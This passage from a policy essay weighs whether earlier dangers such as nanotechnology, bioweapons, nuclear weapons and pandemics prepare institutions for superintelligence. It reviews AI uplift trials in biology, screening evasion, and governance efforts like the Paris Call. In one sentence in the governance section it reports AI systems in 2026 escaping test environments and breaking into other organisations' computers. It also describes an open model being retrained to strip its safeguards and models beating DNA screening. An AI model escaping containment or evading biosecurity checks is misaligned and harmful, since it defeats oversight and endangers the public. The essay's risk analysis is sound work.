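5. Even in their conservative case, AI's research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches humans, which comes to about ten-million-fold over ten years.

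The weakest step in the argument is the allowance for experiments, which is a guess. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress will be slower in fields that depend on expensive or lengthy experiments, such as drug development, but argue that the average can still be very fast if mathematics, computer science and simulation advance quickly enough. They may be right about the average, but if AI speeds up the design of weapons more than the testing of medicines, fast average progress could leave people less safe.

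If they are right, nanotechnology that would otherwise have taken fifty years to develop might come within five years of superintelligence, or within months. Whether the faster arrival makes nanotechnology more dangerous depends largely on how quickly people can build defences.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one dangerous new capability appears each year for fifty years, and that people need a year to build a defence against each. They would always face one undefended danger, so their total exposure would be fifty danger-years. If AI instead brought all fifty capabilities within five years, and each defence still took a year, people would face about ten undefended dangers at a time for a tenth as long, so their total exposure would be the same.

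Compression alone therefore leaves *r* at about 1. AI lowers *r* only if it also shortens the time it takes to build a defence. If it cut that time to six months, total exposure would halve. But if it also tripled the number of people who could use each capability, the risk would be one and a half times what it would have been without AI.

This probably understates the risk of compressing technological progress into a shorter period, because a government that can cope with one emergency may not be able to cope with ten. People don't make decisions faster when technology advances faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in a tenth of the time. In their scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. AI advisers would help, but governments would still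 need years to negotiate some treaties, and officials would still serve terms of several years.

### What can wait for superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse also answer people who think the control problem is the only thing worth preparing for. These people argue that an uncontrolled superintelligence would take over and nothing else would matter, while a controlled one could solve the remaining problems. This is close to the superintelligence-first argument, and MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with it in some cases. They expect nanotechnology to come late in the burst of progress, when much better AI would be available to help. They therefore see limited value in preparing for it now, although they would like a few people to become experts in it.

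Other dangers could come too early for superintelligence to reduce them, because an AI well short of superintelligence might be enough to help somebody make highly destructive weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about technologies such as new biological weapons, much larger nuclear arsenals and swarms of tiny drones. They calculate that one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar, and a swarm currently costs far less to build than to stop. They expect the yearly risk of a global catastrophe to be significantly higher for many years.

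Premise 2 of the superintelligence-first argument, that superintelligence would reduce the other dangers, therefore looks stronger for nanotechnology than for synthetic biology. Bostrom compared a world with superintelligence to one without it. This leaves out the years in between, when AI may be good enough to help an attacker but not to organise the defence of a whole society.

People could use those years to prepare. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest installing ultraviolet lamps indoors, stockpiling protective equipment and building systems that identify and track new pathogens. They also want governments to remove obstacles to using AI. When they wrote, American and British officials working on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the best publicly available models. A superintelligence wouldn't reduce the danger much if public health officials weren't allowed to consult it.

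### A superintelligence that obeys

A superintelligence could also increase the danger by doing exactly what people ask. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence confers, whether a human or the machine uses it. He made the same point in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), where he wrote that an "entirely obedient" system could do humanity a great deal of damage if it served a dictator or a doomsday cult.

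The cult he has in mind is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese group that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them with scientific training. Its leaders predicted an apocalypse and then tried to cause one with chemical and biological weapons. They killed dozens of people and harmed thousands, but fell far short of their goal. Superintelligence could give such groups the competence they usually lack. Nielsen similarly objects to enhancing humans, because people who understand the world better may also discover more ways to destroy it.

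Nielsen expects some superintelligences to be designed to refuse to help, but not all of them. Armed forces will want systems without such limits, and so will some open-source developers, who can reuse the techniques that companies developed for safer products. People can also remove the limits from an existing model. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who retrained an open model for a few hundred dollars, making it far more helpful for obtaining pandemic viruses.

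Nielsen himself thinks the best reply is that defenders will have superintelligence too, along with institutions such as police forces and DNA screening. He agrees that people usually deal with the problems of a new technology as they come up, and he expects this to work with AI for a while. It stops working if the dangers grow faster than institutions can adapt, or if some attack is much easier than any defence. He compares the problem to fire, which one person can start at no cost. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fire, although societies have had thousands of years to learn to build safely.

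The strength of this argument depends on whether there is a cheap, easy way for a small group to cause a catastrophe, which Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin". He thinks people will probably discover one eventually, but says he can't prove it and that experts' opinions depend on intuitions from their own fields. Defenders have a much better chance if the worst weapons still take years of skilled work to build after an AI has described them.

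Defenders might also have a head start. Whoever built the first superintelligence could use it to look for such weapons and prepare for them before anyone else had a comparable system. But the head start would have to last longer than it takes to build the defences, and a defence that has to go into every large building takes a long time to install.

Otherwise the leader would have to stop everyone else from building a superintelligence, and so become a singleton. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected to Nielsen that if a single superintelligence is going to take over anyway, what matters is whether it's under control. Nielsen replied that companies already have commercial reasons to work on control, so extra effort would do more good elsewhere. This is a reasonable answer about what people should work on, but it doesn't refute Byrnes, because a controlled singleton could prevent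 most of the misuse that worries Nielsen.

### Whether the danger would ever end

Even if a superintelligence made nanotechnology safe, somebody might later invent something worse. David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, questions the popular idea that humanity is in a short period of high risk, and that the risk will become very low if people survive it. Those who believe this usually blame the high risk on powerful technology. But technology will become more powerful still, so by the same reasoning the risk should keep rising. At a risk of 20% a century, Thorstad's pessimistic example, humanity would have a 64% chance of surviving two centuries but only about an 11% chance of surviving ten.

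Thorstad doubts that greater wisdom or wealth would be enough to bring the risk down. Protective technologies can also add dangers. A machine that pushes asteroids away from the Earth, for instance, could push one towards it. He deliberately leaves AI out of his argument, so he isn't directly disputing that superintelligence could end the dangerous period. But if he's right about everything else, the hope that the risk will fall depends heavily on AI.

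In a comment quoted in EA Forum's *Time of perils*, Carl Shulman says the risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, and that this doesn't depend on any single technology. Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation would protect people from disease. Local manufacturing would let a damaged economy regrow, and settlements in space would survive a disaster on Earth. AI under human control would block threats from other AI and enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction. A superintelligence could help with all of these.

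Commenters on Thorstad's post argued that high risk followed by low risk isn't a strange pattern. For example, someone who is shot at and gets away is soon about as safe as before. One commenter asked whether a person who woke from cryogenic sleep in the 41st century should expect it to be as dangerous as the 21st. Another replied that this example counts only the worlds where people survive. If people are still around after two thousand years, the risk probably wasn't very high for most of that time, but that doesn't show how likely people today are to survive that long.

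Shulman's list is a good reason to think that a safe world is possible, but a weaker reason to expect superintelligence to bring one about in time. He allowed a few centuries for everything on the list, while MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of new dangers within a decade. AI would speed up the protections too, but people would still have to build most of them.

### AI and biological attack

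Biology offers the best evidence, because AI is already helping both offense and defense. Since 2025, some developers have treated their strongest models as possibly able to help people make biological weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards that May because it couldn't rule out that the model would give novices significant help. OpenAI took a similar step with its ChatGPT agent in July. Both companies were acting as a precaution, and neither had shown that a novice could succeed.

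The largest test of that question so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found little effect. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters.

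Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. But the people with AI got further on average and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any one AI model, perhaps because it's easier to learn a manual skill by watching somebody do it.

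The trial could easily have missed a real effect. The team had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few people finished that even a doubling of the odds would probably not have been statistically significant. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since both the models and people's skill at using them will improve. But they gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to set up.

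AI helps much more with biology done on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices weren't making full use of them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

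The gap between these two results suggests that the main obstacle for a novice is physical skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. But novices could need less physical skill if machines do the laboratory work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI systems on tasks that combine biology with programming, and the leading models match or exceed human experts. In one experiment, a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then joined pieces of DNA, though this is still far from making a weapon.

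AI can also design some viruses. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that they had used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. These viruses can't infect people, and the team had excluded viruses that can from the training data. Doctors might eventually use such viruses to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Still, the experiment made it harder to argue that AI can't design a working virus.

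Developers' own tests don't necessarily measure the total danger. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether the developer's new model, Beam, would help novices more than Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a virus that could serve as a weapon. Experts assessed the plans against 14 criteria, and nobody did any laboratory work. This comparison is a sensible way to measure the danger one more model adds. But if every developer compares its model with another developer's last release, each new model may look acceptable while the total danger keeps growing.

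### AI and biological defence

Many of the same abilities help defenders. AI predicts the shapes of a virus's proteins and proposes molecules that might stick to them, which helps scientists design vaccines and drugs, though design was already the quick part of developing them. Moderna settled on the sequence for its Covid-19 vaccine within days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise the vaccine until December, and most of that year went on trials and manufacturing. AI may shorten the trials by choosing better candidates, but doctors will still have to wait to see whether vaccinated people stay healthy.

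Detection has a similar limit. AI can search the genetic material in wastewater for sequences that don't match any known organism. But somebody still has to collect the samples and pay for the sequencing, and most of the world doesn't do this routinely.

Screening DNA orders is more encouraging, because much of the defence is software. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening programs no longer recognised them. Before publishing, the team worked with the programs' makers on a fix, and the improved versions caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

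The repair helps only if companies install it and customers can't order from companies that haven't. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) cites an open letter from the same year in favour of mandatory screening and record-keeping. The AI systems keep improving, and according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, they now do better than the median human expert on tests of evading the screening.

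### Which side is ahead

On this evidence, AI is helping attackers more than defenders, though probably not by much. An attacker benefits as soon as a model gives good advice, while defenders often have to wait for a regulator to approve a vaccine, a company to install a program or a government to provide funding. Laboratory work is the main obstacle for attackers, but the best evidence for this comes from models that were a year and a half old by December 2026.

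Defenders have large advantages that these experiments don't measure. Far more people use AI to cure diseases than to cause them, and the people working on cures have more money and better laboratories. A superintelligence might also remove some of the delays, for example by running factories or predicting a vaccine's effects so well that trials could be short. So *r* could be above 1 in the years before superintelligence and well below 1 afterwards.

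If so, the order that matters most for biology is between physical defences and the AI systems that could help a novice in the laboratory. Waiting for a superintelligence to provide the defences would leave people exposed. Ultraviolet lamps, stockpiles and mandatory screening don't depend on any new discovery, so governments could put them in place first.

To settle whether AI favours attack or defence, researchers would have to measure both in the same field, repeatedly, as the models improve. They could run a larger version of the trial by Hong and colleagues every year, and also time how long defenders take to identify an unfamiliar but harmless test virus, design a countermeasure and prepare to mass-produce it. Suppose the share of novices who succeed rose from 5% to 20%, while the defenders' time fell from 300 days to 100. There would be four times as many capable attackers with a third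 as much time to strike, so the danger, measured by multiplying the two, would have grown by about a third. If the defenders' time had fallen to 50 days, the danger would have shrunk by about a third. The Microsoft team did something similar for DNA screening when it measured both the weakness and the repair, but only once and only for software.

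## Whether earlier dangers have built institutions that later ones could use

If the footstool argument is right, the dangers people have already faced should have left them better prepared for AI. Governments have lived with nuclear weapons since 1945, and they have also tried to control chemical weapons, biological weapons and pandemics. We can partly test the argument by looking at what institutions people built each time, whether they worked, and whether anyone reused them for a different technology.

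Bostrom has come to recommend something similar. A footnote in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) advises policymakers to put more effort into existing global coordination problems, partly as practice for larger ones. People could get this practice without waiting for nanotechnology.

### Nuclear weapons

The most ambitious plan for controlling nuclear weapons came in March 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima. A group of American experts led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed that a United Nations authority should own the world's uranium and run every nuclear activity with a military use. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the group didn't think inspections would be enough. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would gain a decisive advantage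 if the arrangement collapsed.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, made it much harder for the Soviet Union to accept. He wanted to abolish the Security Council veto in nuclear matters and punish violators swiftly, possibly with an atomic attack. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the Americans had given up much. The Soviet Union proposed instead that the United States destroy its bombs within three months, and that each country punish its own violators. In December, ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. By then both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda. There were fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

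This failure counts against the footstool argument, because conditions for cooperation were unusually good in some ways. People had just been through a world war, they had seen what the bomb could do, and many of the scientists who built it were campaigning for international control. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a frightening technology can make radical proposals respectable, and even official policy, but that support for them may be shallow. They think any one of several reasons would probably have been enough to make this attempt fail. They also warn that this is a single case, and that one large shock might have changed the outcome.

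Governments later settled for less. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear power and checks that countries don't divert nuclear material into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections, and the five that had already tested them promised to work towards disarmament.

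This more modest system has done fairly well. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them in 2026. The treaty deserves only part of the credit, since many countries had American or Soviet protection and didn't need their own bomb. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post about the lessons for AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than giving one body a monopoly.

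The agency can inspect only what governments let it see. Its inspectors missed a secret Iraqi weapons programme that came to light after the Gulf War of 1991, and many countries then agreed to give them wider access. In September 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that inspectors had done no fieldwork in Iran for more than six months, apart from one visit to a power station. *AIEA estima que capacidade de energia nuclear pode mais que triplicar* (2026) also reports his complaint that North Korea was continuing its weapons programme. Grossi had called the treaty an effective tool in June, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA chief highlights verification role in potential US-Iran nuclear deal* (2026), though the agency's head would be expected to say so.

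People also learned from the near misses they heard about. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 frightened the American and Soviet governments, and within a year they had set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that it was a false alarm. The Soviet government kept the incident secret, so it couldn't prompt any agreement.

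Most of this learning stayed within the nuclear field. In the early 1970s, for example, the US House Foreign Affairs Committee published *The Baruch Plan*, a history of Baruch's failure, hoping it would help negotiators in the next round of talks on long-range nuclear weapons.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Biologists agreed on precautions before anything had gone wrong. In 1974 some of them asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. About 140 people met the following February at Asilomar, in California, to decide how to restart the work safely. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, and not to do the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research in the United States, turned the agreement into rules in 1976. Scientists mostly followed them,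 and the accidents people feared didn't happen. It's hard to know how much the rules contributed, because the experiments turned out to be safer than people had thought.

The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had banned these weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the violation only in 1992.

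Chemical weapons have a much stronger treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 with its own inspectors, and by 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes. But inspectors can't find everything. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over its declared weapons, but its government kept using chlorine as a weapon.

From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated an inspection system for biological weapons that borrowed heavily from the successful one for chemical weapons, with declarations, visits and a permanent organisation. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors.

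This is probably the closest historical case to a direct test of the footstool argument, and the transfer failed even though the two kinds of weapon are similar enough that diplomats had long discussed them together. Part of the reason is technical. A chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material and usually a dedicated factory, whereas somebody can grow a dangerous bacterium from a small sample with equipment that vaccine makers also need. AI poses the same difficulty, because a data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that trains a harmless model.

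### Covid-19

Covid-19, which nearly everybody survived, resembles the kind of catastrophe that some people hope would prepare the world for later dangers. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that it led to about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. Governments responded by negotiating the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's member states adopted on 20 May 2025. WHO calls the agreement the first of its kind.

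The agreement isn't in force because governments haven't finished an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data in return for fairer access to the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. In a pandemic, participating companies would give WHO quick access to about 20% of their production. Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026) attributes the deadlock to conflicting interests among developing countries, the United States and rich European countries.

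Negotiators missed their first deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex in May 2026, and they met again that November without finishing it. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Nobody can sign the agreement until the annex is finished. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) describes a September meeting where countries were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential. Some delegates saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. But in November WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told negotiators that the deadline "is the next pandemic", according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), a Canadian commentary hostile to the treaty.

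A disaster can teach people to make better tools and also leave them less willing to cooperate, so it's not obvious whether the world is better prepared for a pandemic than it was in 2019. Scientists can design vaccines faster, more cities look for viruses in sewage, and governments have strengthened the international rules for declaring a health emergency. But the United States, which used to be WHO's largest funder, left the organisation in January 2026. The previous August, it had also cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the technology behind some of the fastest Covid vaccines.

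Smaller epidemics seem to have done more to prepare the countries they hit. Taiwan set up a national command centre after the SARS epidemic of 2003. It recorded only seven Covid deaths in 2020. After an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in 2015, South Korea changed its rules so that officials could approve tests quickly in an emergency. It approved its first commercial Covid test in early February 2020, weeks before the United States had tests that worked reliably.

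The institutions Taiwan built after SARS seem to have helped it against COVID-19. But New Zealand also had very few deaths in 2020 without having suffered a serious SARS outbreak, so being an island that could close its borders may explain much of Taiwan's success. The earlier danger was also a respiratory virus, so the same hospitals, tests and quarantine laws were useful the second time. They wouldn't be useful against a dangerous computer program.

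### Mirror life

In synthetic biology, people have also tried to prevent a danger years before anybody could create it. Many of the molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth mostly uses one form of each. Biologists might eventually build a "mirror" bacterium from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either.

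In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should build a mirror organism without strong evidence that it would be safe. They published a 299-page technical report to support the warning. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of the scientists had previously seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal and changed their minds when they analysed the risks. The group thought the ability to build one was at least a decade away.

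Scientists discussed the problem at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. In July 2026 the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy for preventing anyone from creating mirror life, and a conference in Singapore discussed the subject in September. The Kazakh news site KZ24 reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers also warned about it, and that *The Economist* urged countries not to fund the work and to control orders for the unusual ingredients needed. British government advisers were less certain about the danger, because a bacterium's reversed structure might also make it less able to infect people.

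In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that pretty much everyone agrees mirror life shouldn't happen. But Ireland finds that stopping it is harder than one might expect. Researchers want to keep making individual mirror molecules, which could become long-lasting drugs, so somebody has to decide which experiments come too close to making a living mirror cell.

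Mirror life is an encouraging case so far, because scientists gave up an ambition of their own after thinking about it, without a disaster or even a near miss to prompt them. But they haven't had to give up much yet. Nobody could have built the organism in the past two years anyway, and the valuable products don't require one. AI companies would have to give up something they can already build and that earns them a lot of money.

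### How long it takes

If superintelligence is only a few years away, institutions also have to be built quickly. Each time below is measured from an obvious starting point to a functioning institution.

| Danger | Starting point | Institution | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Hiroshima, 1945 | IAEA, 1957 | 12 years |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Hiroshima, 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty in force, 1970 | 25 years |
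| Chemical weapons | First large gas attack, 1915 | Treaty with inspectors in force, 1997 | 82 years |
| Genetic engineering | Scientists' call for a pause, 1974 | American research rules, 1976 | 2 years |
| Pandemics | Covid-19, 2020 | Pandemic Agreement, still not open for signature | More than 6 years |

The starting points are debatable. Governments banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925, for instance, but not their possession. But only one of these institutions appeared within the three years that worry Christiano. Genetic engineering was easier to regulate quickly because few laboratories were doing it and one agency paid for much of the work in the leading country. AI's closest equivalent to that agency may be the handful of companies that make advanced chips and the machines that print them, because governments can pressure those companies without a worldwide treaty.

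### What AI governance has borrowed

Politicians who want to control AI often bring up the IAEA. In September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, proposed an international body that would set standards, help verify them, and bring governments together when AI crossed certain thresholds. Støre compared it to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders endorsed the proposal, none of them from the United States, China, Britain or France. The statement isn't binding and doesn't specify the thresholds.

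CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN framework convention and perhaps a new institution. He mentioned the IAEA's role in verification and the International Telecommunication Union's role in setting technical standards. He thinks it is too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between superpowers and the money that companies can make.

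Zaidi and Dafoe argue that AI would be harder to control than nuclear technology was because private companies lead the research, much of the knowledge is public, and it's harder to verify what a rival is doing. They add that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can survive an attack and strike back, but there is no obvious point at which a country would have enough AI. Vadim Kozyulin, a Russian foreign-policy scholar, told the news site Lenta.ru that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because controlling the technology's spread would be too difficult.

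These proposals borrow an idea more than an institution. The IAEA's inspectors know how to account for uranium, but that skill would be of little use in a data centre. Diplomats could reuse parts of the agency's legal design, such as its voting rules or how inspectors report violations. That might save them some time, but a good template wouldn't have settled the long arguments over the Pandemic Agreement, which were about who would get what.

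AI companies have borrowed more concretely from biology. Asilomar's principle of matching precautions to risk developed into the numbered safety levels that biology laboratories use today. In 2023 Anthropic loosely modelled its own AI Safety Levels on them, requiring stronger safeguards for more capable models, and other companies have adopted similar policies. Safeguards did pass from one dangerous technology to another in this case, but it took nearly fifty years, and the companies write their own rules. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) describes a stricter proposal, made by about 400 scientists in October 2026, for an international body to oversee containment standards. Under these standards, companies would at first keep new models cut off from outside networks.

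Some of the most useful ideas come from industries that never threatened humanity. In November, Secretary-General António Guterres told the UN Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers of these technologies to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A day earlier, he had asked countries to be more open about serious AI incidents and near misses so that they could learn from each other. Airlines have shared this kind of information about their own incidents for decades, which has made passengers much safer. If countries can learn the practice from aviation, there is less reason to want nanotechnology before superintelligence.

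### Weaker AI as the lesser challenge

The earlier danger that best prepares institutions for superintelligence may be AI itself. Systems that are dangerous but not yet superintelligent have to come first anyway, so nobody needs to change the order of technologies or hold anything back for decades. People would also be learning about AI rather than about a different technology. In 2026 AI systems escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' computers, which gives an early indication of how governments and companies respond to such dangers.

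Several governments and companies responded quickly, at least in writing, by signing a declaration known as the Paris Call on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including Britain, France, Japan, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The developers promised to disclose known risks and to keep the means to shut their models down, even during training. Governments promised to protect whistleblowers. All the signers agreed to work on common tests and faster alerts, but they agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation on serious incidents would help.

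The declaration has gaps. It allows outside testing only "where appropriate", and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed it, and that nobody had explained how to enforce it. The American treasury secretary attended the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power. The main American companies had already signed an agreement at the White House in September, but that was also voluntary.

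Two weeks after the Paris meeting, Guterres asked countries to develop a worldwide framework for managing AI risks within a year. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) says countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements. He spoke at a summit in Barbados, where participants also wanted poorer countries to get shared access to computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The argument over the pandemic annex is partly about a similar bargain, in which countries that accept a duty expect a share of the benefits.

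The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development in September. But the Paris Call, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed, doesn't commit anyone to slow down.

The European Union has the strongest powers, and they didn't come from the incidents. European legislators passed the AI Act in 2024, and since August 2026 it has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine the companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the news site Report, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the Act was sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI systems. If she is right, officials can respond to an incident without waiting for a new agreement, so small disasters may do more good where a law already exists.

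None of this amounts to an international inspectorate or a binding limit on how capable AI may become. A few months is a short time to judge these efforts, but a fast start isn't very good evidence that they will succeed. The United Nations created a commission on atomic energy less than six months after Hiroshima, and its negotiations had failed by the end of 1946.

In most ways, weaker AI would prepare us for superintelligence better than nanotechnology would. But it may also make superintelligence more dangerous, because each more capable system helps companies build the next one. The technical lessons may stop working too, since a method that contains today's models could fail against a system that understands the method better than its designers do. Institutions should carry over more easily, because a regulator that can order a company to stop training a model doesn't need to outwit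 the model.

### What we can learn from dangers people survived

One problem with using history this way is that people can only study dangers that someone survived. Suppose the chance that a nuclear war would kill everyone at some point between 1945 and today was either 1% or 50%. In both cases, any historian alive today would find that no such war had happened. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper. Some philosophers reply that the survivors' existence is evidence for the lower figure, since survival was more likely at 1% than at 50%.

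The problem is less serious for disasters that kill only some people, such as Covid-19 or a limited nuclear war. It also affects the footstool argument's two claims differently. The first claim is that people will probably survive the lesser danger, and past survival may be little evidence of that. The second is that they will then handle the next danger better. Survivors can check whether their institutions were useful for anything else, and mostly they weren't. The record may even make such institutions look more useful than they are, since careful worlds are more likely to survive.

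Records of near misses can help test the first claim. It would be reassuring if historians found that ordinary safeguards had stopped most nuclear false alarms early, but if many had ended only because someone like Petrov made a good guess, that would suggest people had been lucky.

Better evidence of transfer would have to show that experience with one danger changed what people did about another. Speeches that mention the IAEA don't show this. An AI inspectorate that hired former weapons inspectors would be more convincing evidence if their methods caught violations that other people missed. Researchers could also compare countries, as with SARS and Covid-19, to see whether governments with strong nuclear or biosafety regulators respond faster to AI incidents than equally rich governments without them.

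The earliest evidence will probably come from weaker AI. The signers of the Paris Call have promised to improve how they share information about serious incidents. If a company reports the next escape within days, and its competitors fix the same weakness before their own models exploit it, the failures of 2026 will have led to useful institutions.

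## What nanotechnology would do to computing and manufacturing

A world that had survived nanotechnology would face superintelligence with nanotechnology as well as new institutions. Bostrom did not examine some of the effects this would have, including better computers and cheap physical capital (factories, machines and buildings). These could raise *s′*, the risk from superintelligence when it comes second, perhaps by enough to cancel out the benefit of whatever people had learned. The size of the effect depends on how well nanotechnology would work, if it works at all.

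### Is it feasible?

Drexler made his technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT. The book describes a factory small enough to sit on a desk. Conveyors bring in reactive molecules, positioning devices press each one against a chosen spot so that it bonds there, and larger devices join the small parts into bigger ones. Drexler expected enormous output because a moving part made a million times smaller can repeat its motion about a million times as often, so each kilogram of machinery does a million times as much work.

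Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. Their letters appear in Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003). Smalley had argued that a machine would need several tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers and would instead position whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together.

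Smalley then asked what would do the job instead. Something like an enzyme would need water, he argued, and nobody can make steel or silicon crystals in water. Drexler said his factories would work without enzymes or a solvent, because holding two molecules in the right position speeds up the intended reaction and prevents others. Smalley still thought that pushing molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, and that very few reactions would work reliably.

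Experiments now bear on this last point. CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, has carried out several reactions in a vacuum by positioning the reactants mechanically, without enzymes. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, removed single hydrogen atoms from a silicon chip. They lined up a reactive molecule with the target atom and moved the two closer in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre. At a distance, an energy barrier keeps the hydrogen on the silicon. The barrier shrinks as the gap closes, and when it vanishes the hydrogen moves to the molecule. This worked in 27 of 28 trials.

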